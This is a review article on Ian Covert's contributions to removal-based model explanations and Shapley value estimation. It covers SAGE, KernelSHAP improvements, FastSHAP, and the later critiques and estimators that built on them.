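# The influence and reception of Ian Covert's work on removal-based explanations and Shapley value estimation

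## Shapley values, feature removal and Covert's four main proposals

Machine-learning models such as neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees often predict well, but nobody can tell from their parameters why they gave a particular answer. Feature attribution, a common response to this problem, gives each input feature (a patient's age, a pixel, the activity of a gene) a number for how much it contributed to the model's behaviour. Many attribution methods calculate this number by withholding features and recording how the output changes. A popular group of these methods divides the credit using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory introduced in 1953.

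Ian Covert is a computer scientist who completed a PhD at the University of Washington under Su-In Lee with the dissertation *Transparent Machine Learning* (2023). A copy of Covert's home page lists a subsequent postdoctoral position at Stanford with James Zou and Tatsunori Hashimoto.

In *Shapley values*, part of a course they taught on the subject, Covert and Lee (2022) named two challenges in applying Shapley values to models: removing features and estimating the values. Covert's four main proposals divide the same way. The framework Explaining by Removing and the importance measure SAGE concern what to compute. An improved version of the estimator KernelSHAP and the learned explainer FastSHAP concern how to compute it with a manageable amount of computation.

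### The Shapley value

Shapley values are defined for a set $D$ of $d$ players, any subset $S$ of which is called a coalition. A value function $v(S)$ gives the worth of each coalition. Chen (2022), in *Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Value Feature Attributions*, a thesis from the same Washington group, uses the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. In model explanation, the players are features, and $v(S)$ might be the model's prediction when only the features in $S$ are known.

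The Shapley value of player $i$ is a weighted average of what $i$ adds to each coalition of the others:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

If the players enter a room one at a time in random order, the weight on $S$ is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ are in the room when $i$ arrives, so $\phi_i$ is the average increase in value when $i$ enters.

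Four axioms single out this formula, and no other rule satisfies all of them:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$, the worth of the full group minus that of the empty one.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition receive the same share.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.
- Additivity: if a new game is the sum of two others, each player's share in it is the sum of that player's shares in the two.

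Efficiency is needed to single out the Shapley value. The Banzhaf value, a related rule that gives every coalition equal weight, satisfies the other three axioms, but its shares need not add up to the total.

The formula takes a lot of computation because it requires the value of every coalition, and $d$ features form $2^d$ coalitions. Twelve features form 4,096 coalitions, thirty form more than a billion, and a single evaluation of $v(S)$ may itself require averaging the model's output over many inputs. Shortcuts exist for some kinds of model, such as decision trees, but for an arbitrary model the only practical option is to approximate.

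### Three choices

The axioms constrain how to divide $v$ but not how to define it. Most models cannot run on a partial input, so predicting from only the features in $S$ requires some way of removing the rest. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) named the framework in *Explaining by Removing*, where they argued that much of the explanation literature consists of different answers to this problem, combined with two further choices. They define a removal-based explanation by how the method removes features, which model behaviour it measures as features are removed, and how it summarises the results for each feature.

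Researchers have removed features by setting them to zero, substituting a default such as a grey pixel, blurring part of an image, drawing replacement values from a distribution, and training a separate model for each subset of features. The behaviour being explained might be a single prediction, the error of that prediction, or the average error over a dataset. To summarise the features' influence, one can remove each feature alone and record the drop, compute Shapley values, or search for a small set of features that preserves the prediction.

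Four methods show how the scheme works. LIME perturbs one input many times and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, assigns Shapley values to the features behind one prediction. The older permutation test shuffles one feature's column in the data and records how much accuracy the model loses. Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced SAGE in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) because most research at the time explained single predictions and left open which features matter to a model overall. SAGE gives each feature its Shapley share of the model's reduction in loss over a whole dataset.

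| Method | How it removes features | Behaviour it measures | How it summarises |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Default values for images, random replacement values for tables | One prediction | Coefficients of a fitted linear model |
| SHAP | Conditional removal in its definition, marginal removal in KernelSHAP | One prediction | Shapley value |
| Permutation test | Marginal removal | Loss over a dataset | Each feature removed alone |
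| SAGE | Conditional removal | Loss over a dataset | Shapley value |

In this framework, SAGE differs from SHAP in the model behaviour it measures, and from the permutation test in how it removes features and summarises their influence. LIME is also closely related to SHAP. Covert and colleagues showed that LIME's regression, without its usual penalty on large coefficients, returns Banzhaf values if every coalition has equal weight. With a particular set of weights that favours very small and very large coalitions, it returns Shapley values, and KernelSHAP relies on this result.

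The framework covers 26 existing methods, not counting minor variants. Under its definition, a method has removed a feature only if the output no longer depends on that feature's value. Two techniques don't meet this definition. Blurring leaves large shapes such as mountains visible, and LIME's replacement values for tabular data depend on the original values. The three choices are independent of one another, and many of the possible combinations don't match any existing method. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) pointed out in a shorter workshop version, *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, that each of these unused combinations is a viable new explanation method.

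### Marginal and conditional removal

The choice that has caused most of the argument is between two ways of drawing replacement values. Marginal removal draws the withheld features from the data without regard to the features that stay. Conditional removal draws them from their distribution given the features that stay. In symbols, with $\bar S$ for the withheld features, the two predictions are

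$$\text{marginal: } \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] \qquad\qquad \text{conditional: } \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

The two coincide if the features are statistically independent, but they can be far apart otherwise. For example, suppose the model is $f(x) = x_1$, $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ in the data, both have mean 0, and we want to explain the prediction for an input with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$.

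Three of the four coalitions have the same worth under either rule. The average prediction is 0 when neither feature is known, and the prediction is 1 when $x_1$ or both features are known. The rules differ only for the coalition that contains $x_2$ alone. Marginal removal draws $x_1$ independently of $x_2$, so the average prediction is 0. Conditional removal draws $x_1$ given that $x_2 = 1$. Since one feature is a copy of the other, $x_1$ must also be 1, and the prediction is 1.

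With two features, the Shapley value of each is the average of what it adds when it enters first and what it adds when it enters second. Under marginal removal, $x_1$ adds 1 in either position and $x_2$ adds 0, so the credits are 1 and 0. Under conditional removal, whichever feature enters first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets a credit of 0.5.

Conditional removal therefore gives $x_2$ half the credit even though the model never uses it. This is consistent with the dummy axiom, which applies to the value function rather than the model's code. In the conditional game, $x_2$ contributes because knowing it alone is enough to determine the prediction. A second model, $g(x) = x_2$, makes the same prediction as $f$ on every input that can occur. Conditional removal depends only on such inputs, so it must give both models the same explanation. Marginal removal distinguishes the two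 models, but it does so by evaluating them on combinations that never occur in the data, such as $x_1 = -1$ with $x_2 = 1$.

Covert and colleagues favor conditional removal, mainly because it follows from the laws of probability. Suppose that $f(x)$ estimates the probability of an outcome given a full input. Once a distribution for the data is fixed, the estimate given only $x_S$ must be the average of $f$ over the missing features, with each possible value weighted by its probability given $x_S$. They prove that this is the only way to extend a model to partial inputs that is consistent with the data distribution, both for classifiers and for regression models. Marginal removal is consistent in this way only if the features are independent. In the example, the laws of probability require a prediction of 1 given $x_2 = 1$, but marginal removal predicts 0.

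Their second argument is that conditional removal gives the numbers a meaning in information theory. If a classifier predicts as well as the data allow and is scored by cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, the value function that SAGE uses equals, up to a constant, the mutual information between the outcome and the features in $S$. Mutual information measures how much knowing those features reduces uncertainty about the outcome. On this reading, half the credit for $x_2$ is correct, because the copy carries the same information as the original. They grant that models are rarely optimal in practice, so the reading is approximate.

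Both arguments depend on treating the model's output as a belief about the world. Someone who wants to know what the model computes can reject that premise, and the proof then does not apply. Covert and his co-authors concede much of this, writing that conditional removal can make features appear important even if the model does not use them in a functional sense, and that other removal rules may suit users who care about the mechanism. They also see this property as useful for auditing bias, since an auditor may want to learn that a model relies on a sensitive attribute through a proxy, even when the attribute itself plays no part in the calculation. Chen draws a similar distinction from a study of linear models, where conditional Shapley values spread credit according to dependencies in the data, while marginal ones stay closer to the model's functional form.

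### Eighty methods on three datasets

To see how much the choices matter in practice, Covert and colleagues tested 80 of the possible combinations, 68 of them new, on census records, MNIST (a standard collection of handwritten digits) and gene activity in breast cancer. The true conditional distributions in such data are unknown, so they approximated conditional removal with a surrogate, a second model trained to reproduce the original model's output from partial inputs.

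The census task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The data has only 12 features, few enough to train a separate model for every subset of features and use those models as the best available stand-in for true conditional removal. Covert and his coauthors compared 30 methods on 256 people. Four removal rules gave broadly similar explanations: separate models, the surrogate, marginal removal, and a variant of marginal removal that draws each withheld feature independently. Replacing withheld features with default values or uniform random values gave very different explanations. The surrogate came closest to the separate models on average, though it occasionally made large errors.

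According to the authors, the results are similar because all four rules approximate the conditional distribution. But marginal removal and its variant gave nearly identical results, which, they note, suggests that the features in this dataset depend on one another only weakly or that the model does not pick up the dependence. The census data is therefore an easy test, and the rules may still disagree on data closer to the opposite extreme, the copied-feature example.

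On MNIST the differences were larger, and the experiment exposed a problem with how researchers score explanations. One common score deletes pixels in order of their supposed importance and measures how far the model's loss rises; a higher score is better. The result depends on how the pixels are deleted, and none of the three methods tested was neutral. When the authors replaced deleted pixels with zeros, Shapley explanations based on default values (also zeros) scored 10.3 and those based on the surrogate scored 4.4. When they used the surrogate to delete pixels, the default-value explanations scored 0.5 and the surrogate ones 3.2. The surrogate explanations also scored higher, 3.7 to 0.7, when the authors used a new model trained on incomplete images, but they point out that this method also leans towards conditional removal.

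The breast cancer experiment used data from 510 patients and 100 randomly chosen genes. The authors ranked the genes by importance for telling tumour subtypes apart, then trained new models on the top gene, the top two, and so on up to twenty. The combination of surrogate and Shapley value, which is roughly SAGE, gave the lowest average loss. This is decent evidence that the method finds informative genes, but weaker evidence that it describes the original model faithfully, because the test discards that model and trains others.

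### The cost of computing

Covert and colleagues called the Shapley value "the most complete summary of how a model works", but acknowledged that it is still much slower to compute than the simplest alternatives. Covert's other two proposals address this slowness.

KernelSHAP, from the original SHAP work, estimates Shapley values for any model by fitting a weighted linear regression to a sample of coalitions. Its users had no good way to tell how many samples were enough. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2021) introduced methods to detect convergence and quantify the uncertainty of each estimate, along with a new unbiased version of the estimator.

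Even a better sampler has to start again for each new input. FastSHAP, which Neil Jethani, Covert and others presented in 2022, is an amortized explainer, a model trained once to output Shapley values directly. It can then explain each new input in a single pass through a network.

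## How the removal framework and SAGE were adopted, revised and criticised

### A formal version of the three choices

Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, adopted the three choices from *Explaining by Removing* and gave each a precise mathematical form. To do this, they narrowed the scope to methods that score features, excluding those that search for a small sufficient set. They also added methods that score groups of features jointly.

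Dissatisfaction with the usual axioms motivated them. Several methods can satisfy the same axioms and still give contradictory results, even when the axioms supposedly single out one method. In the copied-feature example, for instance, marginal and conditional removal both produce valid Shapley values but assign different values to $x_2$.

Their main device, the canonical additive decomposition, splits a model into a sum of pieces, one for each group of features. If $f_T$ is the model with every feature outside $T$ removed, the piece for group $S$ is

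$$g_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|} f_T$$

A group's piece is the change in output from restoring the group, minus the pieces that belong to its subsets. In the copied-feature example, conditional removal yields a piece of 1 for each feature and −1 for the pair, because the second copy adds nothing to the first. Splitting the pair's −1 equally between the two features leaves each with a credit of 0.5. Marginal removal yields a piece of 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for everything else.

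Gevaert and Saeys prove that every valid additive decomposition has this form for some way of removing features. They also prove that three things completely determine a removal-based attribution method: the behaviour it explains, the decomposition, and the coefficients it uses to combine the coalitions' values. Even methods with no intended link to game theory therefore summarise some cooperative game.

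Gevaert and Saeys propose replacing the game-theoretic axioms with "functional axioms", which are guarantees about how an explanation relates to the model itself. The game-theoretic dummy axiom, for example, gives no such guarantee for a feature the model ignores. They derive conditions on a method's choices that are sufficient to guarantee particular behaviour.

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, object to classifying methods mainly by how they remove features. They argue that scientists often care about the process that generated the data, and that the model is only a stand-in for it. They would first define the quantity of interest in the population, then choose an estimator and work out its statistical guarantees. As evidence, they note that marginal and conditional SAGE rank features differently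 although both average features out. Covert's framework already separates these two removal rules, so this evidence counts more against coarser groupings than against his.

GRAIL, an explainer for time series such as heartbeats, is weaker evidence of the framework's influence. In *GRAIL*, Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) cite *Explaining by Removing* alongside two other works for the general point that a Shapley explanation depends on how one models an absent feature. They don't use the framework, though they tackle the problem it describes. A stretch of an electrocardiogram has no natural "off" state, and earlier methods replaced a removed stretch with a flat line or noise. GRAIL divides the signal into the intervals that cardiologists name and describes each by readable features such as its level and peak. When a feature is absent, GRAIL draws a replacement value and generates a plausible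 new stretch of signal from it. It then divides the credit using Owen values, a two-level version of the Shapley value for features that belong to groups.

As in Covert's MNIST experiment, the score depended heavily on how the evaluators deleted the evidence. On one set of electrocardiograms, GRAIL's faithfulness score was 0.828 when they regenerated realistic signals and 0.374 when they used a cruder deletion method that left unrealistic signals. On synthetic signals, the score fell from 0.872 to −0.184. Menadjiev and colleagues use Covert's work directly in a faster version of GRAIL, which they train with FastSHAP's objective.

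### SAGE as software and as a measuring tool

SAGE's value function is the reduction in a model's expected loss from knowing the features in $S$:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y, f_\emptyset)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y, f_S(X_S))\bigr]$$

Here $Y$ is the true outcome, $L$ is the loss, $f_S$ is the model's average prediction given only the features in $S$, and $f_\emptyset$ is its average prediction given no features. A feature that makes predictions worse can receive a negative share. Covert defined SAGE with conditional removal, but later authors treat marginal SAGE and conditional SAGE as two separate measures.

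Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) implemented both in *xplainfi*, a package for the statistical language R. They describe SAGE as more widely adopted than SPVIM, a related Shapley measure that other researchers proposed the same year as SAGE. The package uses Covert's permutation estimator, which puts the features in random order, adds them one at a time and records each change in $v$. With 20 features and 30 random orders, it evaluates 601 coalitions instead of more than a million. For conditional SAGE, users can choose among three ways to model dependence between features, two of which also handle categorical data.

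Covert and colleagues used the variation across random orders to put intervals around the SAGE values. Nobody had established how often these intervals contain the true value, so Burk and colleagues left them out, and the package uses the variation only to decide when to stop sampling.

Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, set out to fill this gap. The obvious way to estimate the squared error of a prediction based on $S$ is to draw values for the missing features, average the model's outputs and square the difference from the target. This estimate is biased upward because random error in the average inflates the square. Gnasso removes this bias by splitting the draws into two independent halves and multiplying their two errors. Gnasso also fits the model of feature dependence on one part of the data and computes importances on another,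 and proves that the resulting intervals have the right coverage in large samples, provided the dependence model converges fast enough.

The proof covers a close relative of SAGE, because Gnasso measures error against the full model's prediction instead of the true outcome. The two measures agree under squared loss if the model is optimal, but they can differ sharply for a bad model. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the model predicts $x_1$ although the outcome is unrelated to it, and $x_1$ and the outcome both have variance 1. Using $x_1$ raises the expected squared error from 1 to 2, so SAGE gives it −1. Gnasso's measure gives it +1, since $x_1$ accounts for all the variation in the predictions.

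Gnasso's first simulation used 500 observations of five features, two of them irrelevant, and was run 100 times. The 95% intervals contained the true value in 91% to 96% of runs, depending on the feature. With only 100 runs, chance could explain the 91%. But the five features were independent, so this simulation doesn't test the dependence that conditional removal is meant to handle. The theorem excludes features whose true importance is zero, which are the ones a significance test must get right. For those, Gnasso relies on simulation, where the test made false discoveries at about the intended 5% rate.

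Models with similar accuracy can give conflicting explanations, and an interval of this kind doesn't determine which model to explain. In *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) include both versions of SAGE in a study of how to combine such models. They recommend averaging the models' predictions and explaining the combined model, rather than averaging the separate explanations, because the combined model is usually more accurate. The benefit varies between importance measures.

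Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, used conditional SAGE to measure variable importance. Tabular foundation models are pretrained networks that predict from a table of labelled examples without further training. To test whether such models recover each variable's true importance as well as they predict, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen simulated data for which they could calculate the true Shapley importances. They compared two foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with three kinds of boosted trees and the elastic net, a linear method.

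The SAGE experiments used ten features, samples of 200 or 1,000, three levels of correlation and four kinds of relationship between features and outcome, with 50 repetitions of each combination. Neither the foundation models nor the trees did consistently better on SAGE. On nonlinear data, the rank correlation between estimated and true importances averaged 0.803 for TabPFN-3 and 0.812 for TabICLv2, against 0.788 to 0.816 for the trees. The elastic net was much worse at identifying which variables mattered, scoring 0.485 out of 1 on nonlinear data. The foundation models had a clearer advantage on the study's other importance measures, especially those that score each variable on its own. The researchers did not run SAGE with fifty features because of the computation it required, and even with ten they evaluated it on only 128 points per run.

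### Does conditional SAGE credit too many features?

Reyero Lobo and colleagues also raise a more basic objection, that conditional SAGE violates their proposed "minimal axiom". Under this axiom, a feature should have zero importance if and only if it adds no information about the outcome once all the other features are known. In their demonstration, the outcome depends on one feature alone, but SAGE still gives a positive score to a second feature that has a correlation of 0.6 with the first.

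Under squared loss with an ideal model, the second feature alone explains $0.6^2 = 36\%$ of the variance in the outcome, but it adds nothing once the first is known. Its Shapley share is the average of 36% and 0%, so the error, if it is one, is 18% of the total. The share approaches 50% as the correlation approaches 1, as in the copied-feature example.

The axiom needs a restriction to handle exact copies. When two features are identical, each is redundant given the other, so the axiom would give both zero importance, even though together they determine the outcome. Reyero Lobo and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others, and suggest filtering out duplicates beforehand. This assumption still allows near-copies. With a correlation of 0.99, conditional SAGE attributes 51% of the variance to the real driver and 49% to the near-copy. Leave-one-covariate-out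 (LOCO), which retrains the model without one feature and records the increase in loss, satisfies the axiom here by giving the near-copy zero, but it attributes only about 2% of the variance to the real driver.

Both sides can appeal to Covert's definition of important features as "those whose absence degrades" a model's performance. Reyero Lobo and colleagues take absence to mean removal from the full set of features. SAGE averages over removal from every coalition, and a redundant feature is valuable in a coalition that lacks the feature it duplicates. Covert and his co-authors had already accepted that conditional removal gives credit to proxies that the model doesn't use. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen likewise write that giving a proxy shared credit "is not an error", because Shapley importance and unique contribution are different targets.

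Ewald and colleagues give the most precise account of what a SAGE score means. For a model that is optimal under squared or cross-entropy loss, a nonzero conditional SAGE value implies that the feature is informative about the outcome given at least one set of the other features, possibly the empty set. For cross-entropy the converse also holds. Two correlated features that are jointly unrelated to the outcome therefore both get zero. This makes one criticism by Reyero Lobo and colleagues too strong, since they write that SAGE gives a feature zero only if it is independent of the outcome and of all other features.

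The objection is therefore valid against using SAGE to pick the smallest set of predictors, because a feature can have a positive score without belonging in that set. But the objection doesn't show that SAGE fails at dividing up shared information.

Switching to marginal SAGE is not a safe remedy. Ewald and colleagues fitted a linear model with interactions to data in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ are near-copies and unrelated to the outcome. The fitted model included the terms $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, which cancel on real data but not when marginal removal breaks their correlation. The model explained 99.7% of the variance on test data, yet marginal SAGE gave most of its features negative importance.

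### Changing the value function or the summary

Two other groups of critics go beyond the dispute over correlated features. Neither cites Covert, but both challenge choices that he defends.

In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) keep the Shapley value as the summary but reject the expected prediction as the value function. One of their counterexamples is a model with two features, each 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it outputs −1/2 if $x_2 = 0$ and 3/2 if $x_2 = 1$. The input to explain has both features equal to 1, so the prediction is 1.

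| Known features | Expected prediction | Is a prediction of 1 guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3/4 | No |
| $x_1$ | 1 | Yes |
| $x_2$ | 5/4 | No |
| Both | 1 | Yes |

$x_1$ raises the expected prediction by 1/4 if it enters first and lowers it by 1/4 if it enters second, so its Shapley value is 0. The Shapley value of $x_2$ is 1/4, even though $x_1 = 1$ guarantees the prediction whatever the value of $x_2$. All four inputs are equally likely, so the features are independent, and marginal and conditional removal give the same answer. The counterexample therefore applies to both sides of the older dispute between them.

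Their replacement sets $v(S) = 1$ if fixing the features in $S$ guarantees the same prediction, and 0 otherwise. The credits become 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. In terms of the three choices, the model behaviour being explained is now whether the prediction stays the same, and removing a feature means allowing all its possible values instead of averaging over them.

The example shows that a feature with a Shapley value of zero can still matter. Whether this is a flaw depends on what one wants to know. The standard game explains why the prediction is 1 rather than the average of 3/4, and for that question the two effects of $x_1$ cancel. Létoffé and colleagues define a score as misleading if it is zero for a feature that appears in a minimal guarantee, or nonzero for one that doesn't, and that definition already favours their value function.

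They also compared their tool, nuSHAP, with SHAP on 11 datasets, scoring agreement on the top five features from 0 to 1. They report essentially no correlation, but average scores ranged from 0 on MNIST to 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers. The scores don't show which tool is right. For complex models, nuSHAP checks its guarantees only against a sample of inputs, so "guaranteed" means that the sample contains no exception.

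In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) question the summary rule. Their three steps of choosing a quantity of interest, a value function and an allocation closely match Covert's three choices. They regard efficiency as the only Shapley axiom essential for explanation, because it ties the scores to the quantity being explained. Many other rules are also efficient, including ones that favour orders of entry that respect known causes, whereas the Shapley value weights all orders equally.

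They illustrate the point with a model $f(X) = X_1 + X_2$ and a third feature that the model ignores but that has correlation $\rho$ with $X_1$. The Shapley value assigns the third feature $\rho^2/4$ of the variance, about 20% when $\rho = 0.9$. An alternative, proportional marginal effects, assigns it none and assigns 50% to each of the other two. In this example the alternative satisfies both the minimal axiom and efficiency, while LOCO does not satisfy both.

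This weakens Covert's description of the Shapley value as the most complete summary, since another rule can divide the same total and give the spurious feature no credit. But that rule gives $X_1$ its full 50% no matter how close the correlation is to 1, while at exactly 1 the two features are indistinguishable in the data, and any rule that treats equal players equally must split the credit. A little noise can therefore change which feature gets all the credit, whereas Shapley credit changes gradually. Il Idrissi and colleagues consider the summary less important than the value function, in agreement with much of the removal literature.

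### Testing removal rules on people

All of these arguments concern what an explanation ought to mean. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of removal rule affects the people who use the explanations. Their 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews across five datasets on subjects such as credit, maternal health and financial fraud. For each case, participants saw the model's risk score, usually with a bar chart of Shapley values and short written reasons. They decided whether the case was risky, then rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

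The study compared eight definitions of feature absence and a control without explanations. The researchers computed explanations for all eight with the same kind of amortized explainer so that differences between algorithms would not distort the comparison, and they cite FastSHAP and later work by Covert for this approach. The table gives odds ratios adjusted for case difficulty and experience. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference from the control for accuracy and confidence, and the average across explanations for clarity.

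| Source of replacement values | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Feature's mean | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform random values | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal distribution | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Marginal, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional distribution | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Inputs altered to change the decision | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
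| Real cases with a chosen model output | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the eight reliably improved accuracy. Conditional removal raised confidence the most without improving accuracy, which Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see as a risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Sampling each feature separately produced the clearest explanations. Standard computed scores for explanations did not help predict these reactions. Explanations that concentrated credit on few features were associated with lower confidence, although researchers often assume they are easier to use.

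The shared estimation method picked the same top feature as a slower reference calculation in 80% to 90% of cases for most removal rules, but in only 63% for conditional removal. Some of what participants saw for conditional removal was therefore approximation error, so the study is less conclusive about that rule than about the simpler ones.

For routine case review, the results give no reason to prefer conditional removal and some reason to avoid it where overconfidence is harmful. Drawing features separately looks like a better default if clarity is the aim. Covert's argument for conditional removal still applies when an auditor is looking for proxies for a sensitive attribute.

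## Paired sampling and the estimators that followed improved KernelSHAP

### The regression behind KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP approximates a game by a simple sum. It gives each feature $i$ a coefficient $\beta_i$ and predicts that a coalition is worth $v(\emptyset)$ plus the coefficients of its members. The best coefficients solve a weighted least-squares problem with one constraint:

$$\min_{\beta}\sum_{0<|S|<d}\mu(S)\Bigl(v(\emptyset)+\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i-v(S)\Bigr)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^d\beta_i=v(D)-v(\emptyset)$$

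$$\mu(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

The constraint enforces efficiency. With these weights, the solution is exactly the Shapley values, even if $v$ is far from additive. FastSHAP trains its network on the same regression.

KernelSHAP fits this regression to a sample of coalitions, drawn with probability proportional to $\mu(S)$. An uneven sample can distort the estimates. Suppose a two-player game has $v(\emptyset)=0$, $v(\{1\})=2$, $v(\{2\})=4$ and $v(\{1,2\})=10$. Player 1 adds 2 when entering first and 6 when entering second, so its Shapley value is 4, and player 2's is 6. The full regression gives the same answer, because 4 and 6 sum to 10 and each exceeds the value of that player's single-player coalition by 2. But a sample containing $\{1\}$ three times and $\{2\}$ once gives estimates of 3 and 7.

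### What Covert and Lee added

The solution depends on a matrix $A$, which records how often each pair of features appears together in a coalition, and a vector $b$, which combines the coalitions with their values. KernelSHAP estimates both from its sample, and the interaction between the two estimates makes its errors hard to analyse. Since $A$ doesn't depend on $v$, Covert and Lee's unbiased version calculates $A$ exactly and estimates only $b$, so its results average out to the true Shapley values over repeated runs.

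Covert and Lee found that their unbiased version of KernelSHAP was less accurate than the original. They explained one census prediction 250 times with each estimator, and nearly all the error in both came from variance. The original had negligible bias and much lower variance, so they recommended using it.

An additive game shows why using the exact $A$ makes the estimate worse. KernelSHAP recovers the exact answer for such a game once the sample determines the coefficients, because the errors in $A$ and $b$ cancel. With the exact $A$, the errors in $b$ remain. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) give a more general account in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*. They show that many estimators rely, explicitly or implicitly, on a surrogate for $v$, and that the main sampling error comes from the part of $v$ that the surrogate doesn't capture.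 Unbiased KernelSHAP has a surrogate of zero, so all of $v$ contributes noise.

Covert and Lee also gave users a rule that stops sampling when the largest standard deviation among the Shapley estimates falls below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest estimates. The variance of the unbiased version shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ samples, and the original's appeared to do the same. This rate lets users forecast how long a run will take. For example, halving the tolerance requires four times the samples. In Covert and Lee's tests, the forecasts were too high at first and became more accurate as sampling went on.

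Their most influential technique was paired sampling, which evaluates each sampled coalition together with its complement. They compared four estimators on 100 predictions from each of four datasets. The table gives the number of samples each estimator needed to reach the same accuracy, as a multiple of the fastest estimator's number.

| Estimator | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer |
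|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 381 | 176 | 17,437 | 90 |
| Unbiased, paired | 129 | 91 | 422 | 40 |
| Original KernelSHAP | 12.7 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
| Original, paired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pairing made the original KernelSHAP about nine times faster on average, though the gain on the breast cancer data was only 2.5-fold.

They also adapted the regression to SAGE, drawing one random data point with each coalition instead of averaging over the whole dataset. On the breast cancer data, estimators that computed the full average were too slow to run to convergence.

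### How pairing came to be explained

Covert and Lee could prove only part of what they observed. Their theorem applies to the unbiased version of KernelSHAP, and only for games that meet a certain condition. They found no comparable condition for the original KernelSHAP, the version they recommended.

Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values: Paired-Sampling Approximations*, proved that paired KernelSHAP is exact for any game whose interactions involve at most two players. Besides the empty and full coalitions, it needs only $d-1$ suitably different coalitions and their complements, where $d$ is the number of features, or 58 evaluations for 30 features. They also settled two questions that Covert and Lee had left open, showing that KernelSHAP's variance shrinks at the rate $1/n$ and that KernelSHAP is not strictly unbiased, because there is always some chance that a random sample won't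 determine a unique solution.

Real models often have interactions among three or more features. In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) extended the explanation to all games. PolySHAP adds terms to the regression for groups of features, so a second-order fit has a coefficient for every pair. They proved that paired KernelSHAP returns exactly the same Shapley estimates as a second-order fit to the same paired sample, provided the sample is large enough for the second-order fit. With 101 features, the second-order fit has 5,151 coefficients and needs at least that many evaluations, while KernelSHAP can run with about a hundred. In their experiments, third- and fourth-order fits also agreed under pairing. They conjectured that every odd order matches the next even one, but couldn't prove it.

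The proof came with a general reason in Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. Any game splits into an odd part, which changes sign when a coalition is swapped for its complement $S^c$, and an even part, which stays the same:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(S^c)}{2}\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(S^c)}{2}$$

For the two-player game above, the parts are:

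| Coalition | $v$ | $v_{\text{odd}}$ | $v_{\text{even}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| Player 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Player 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Both | 10 | 5 | 5 |

In the odd part, player 1 adds 4 and player 2 adds 6 regardless of who enters first, so their Shapley values are 4 and 6, as in the original game. In the even part, each player subtracts 2 when entering first and adds 2 when entering second, so both Shapley values are 0.

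The same cancellation happens in every game. In an even game, whatever player $i$ adds to a coalition $S$, it subtracts when joining the coalition of all the other players outside $S$. The Shapley formula gives those two coalitions equal weight, so the even part never affects the Shapley values.

Pairing keeps the even part out of the regression too. Suppose the fit misses a coalition by $a$ and its complement by $b$. The two squared errors add up to

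$$a^2+b^2=2\left(\frac{a-b}{2}\right)^2+2\left(\frac{a+b}{2}\right)^2$$

The first term on the right is the error in the odd part and the second is the error in the even part. Since there is no cross term, least squares fits the two parts separately. In KernelSHAP, the constraint fixes the even part of the fitted sum at a constant, so the coefficients depend only on the odd part. In the two-player game, any paired sample contains $\{1\}$ and $\{2\}$ equally often and gives estimates of exactly 4 and 6.

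This also explains the earlier results, because moving from an odd order to the next even one adds flexibility only in the even part, which does not affect the Shapley values.

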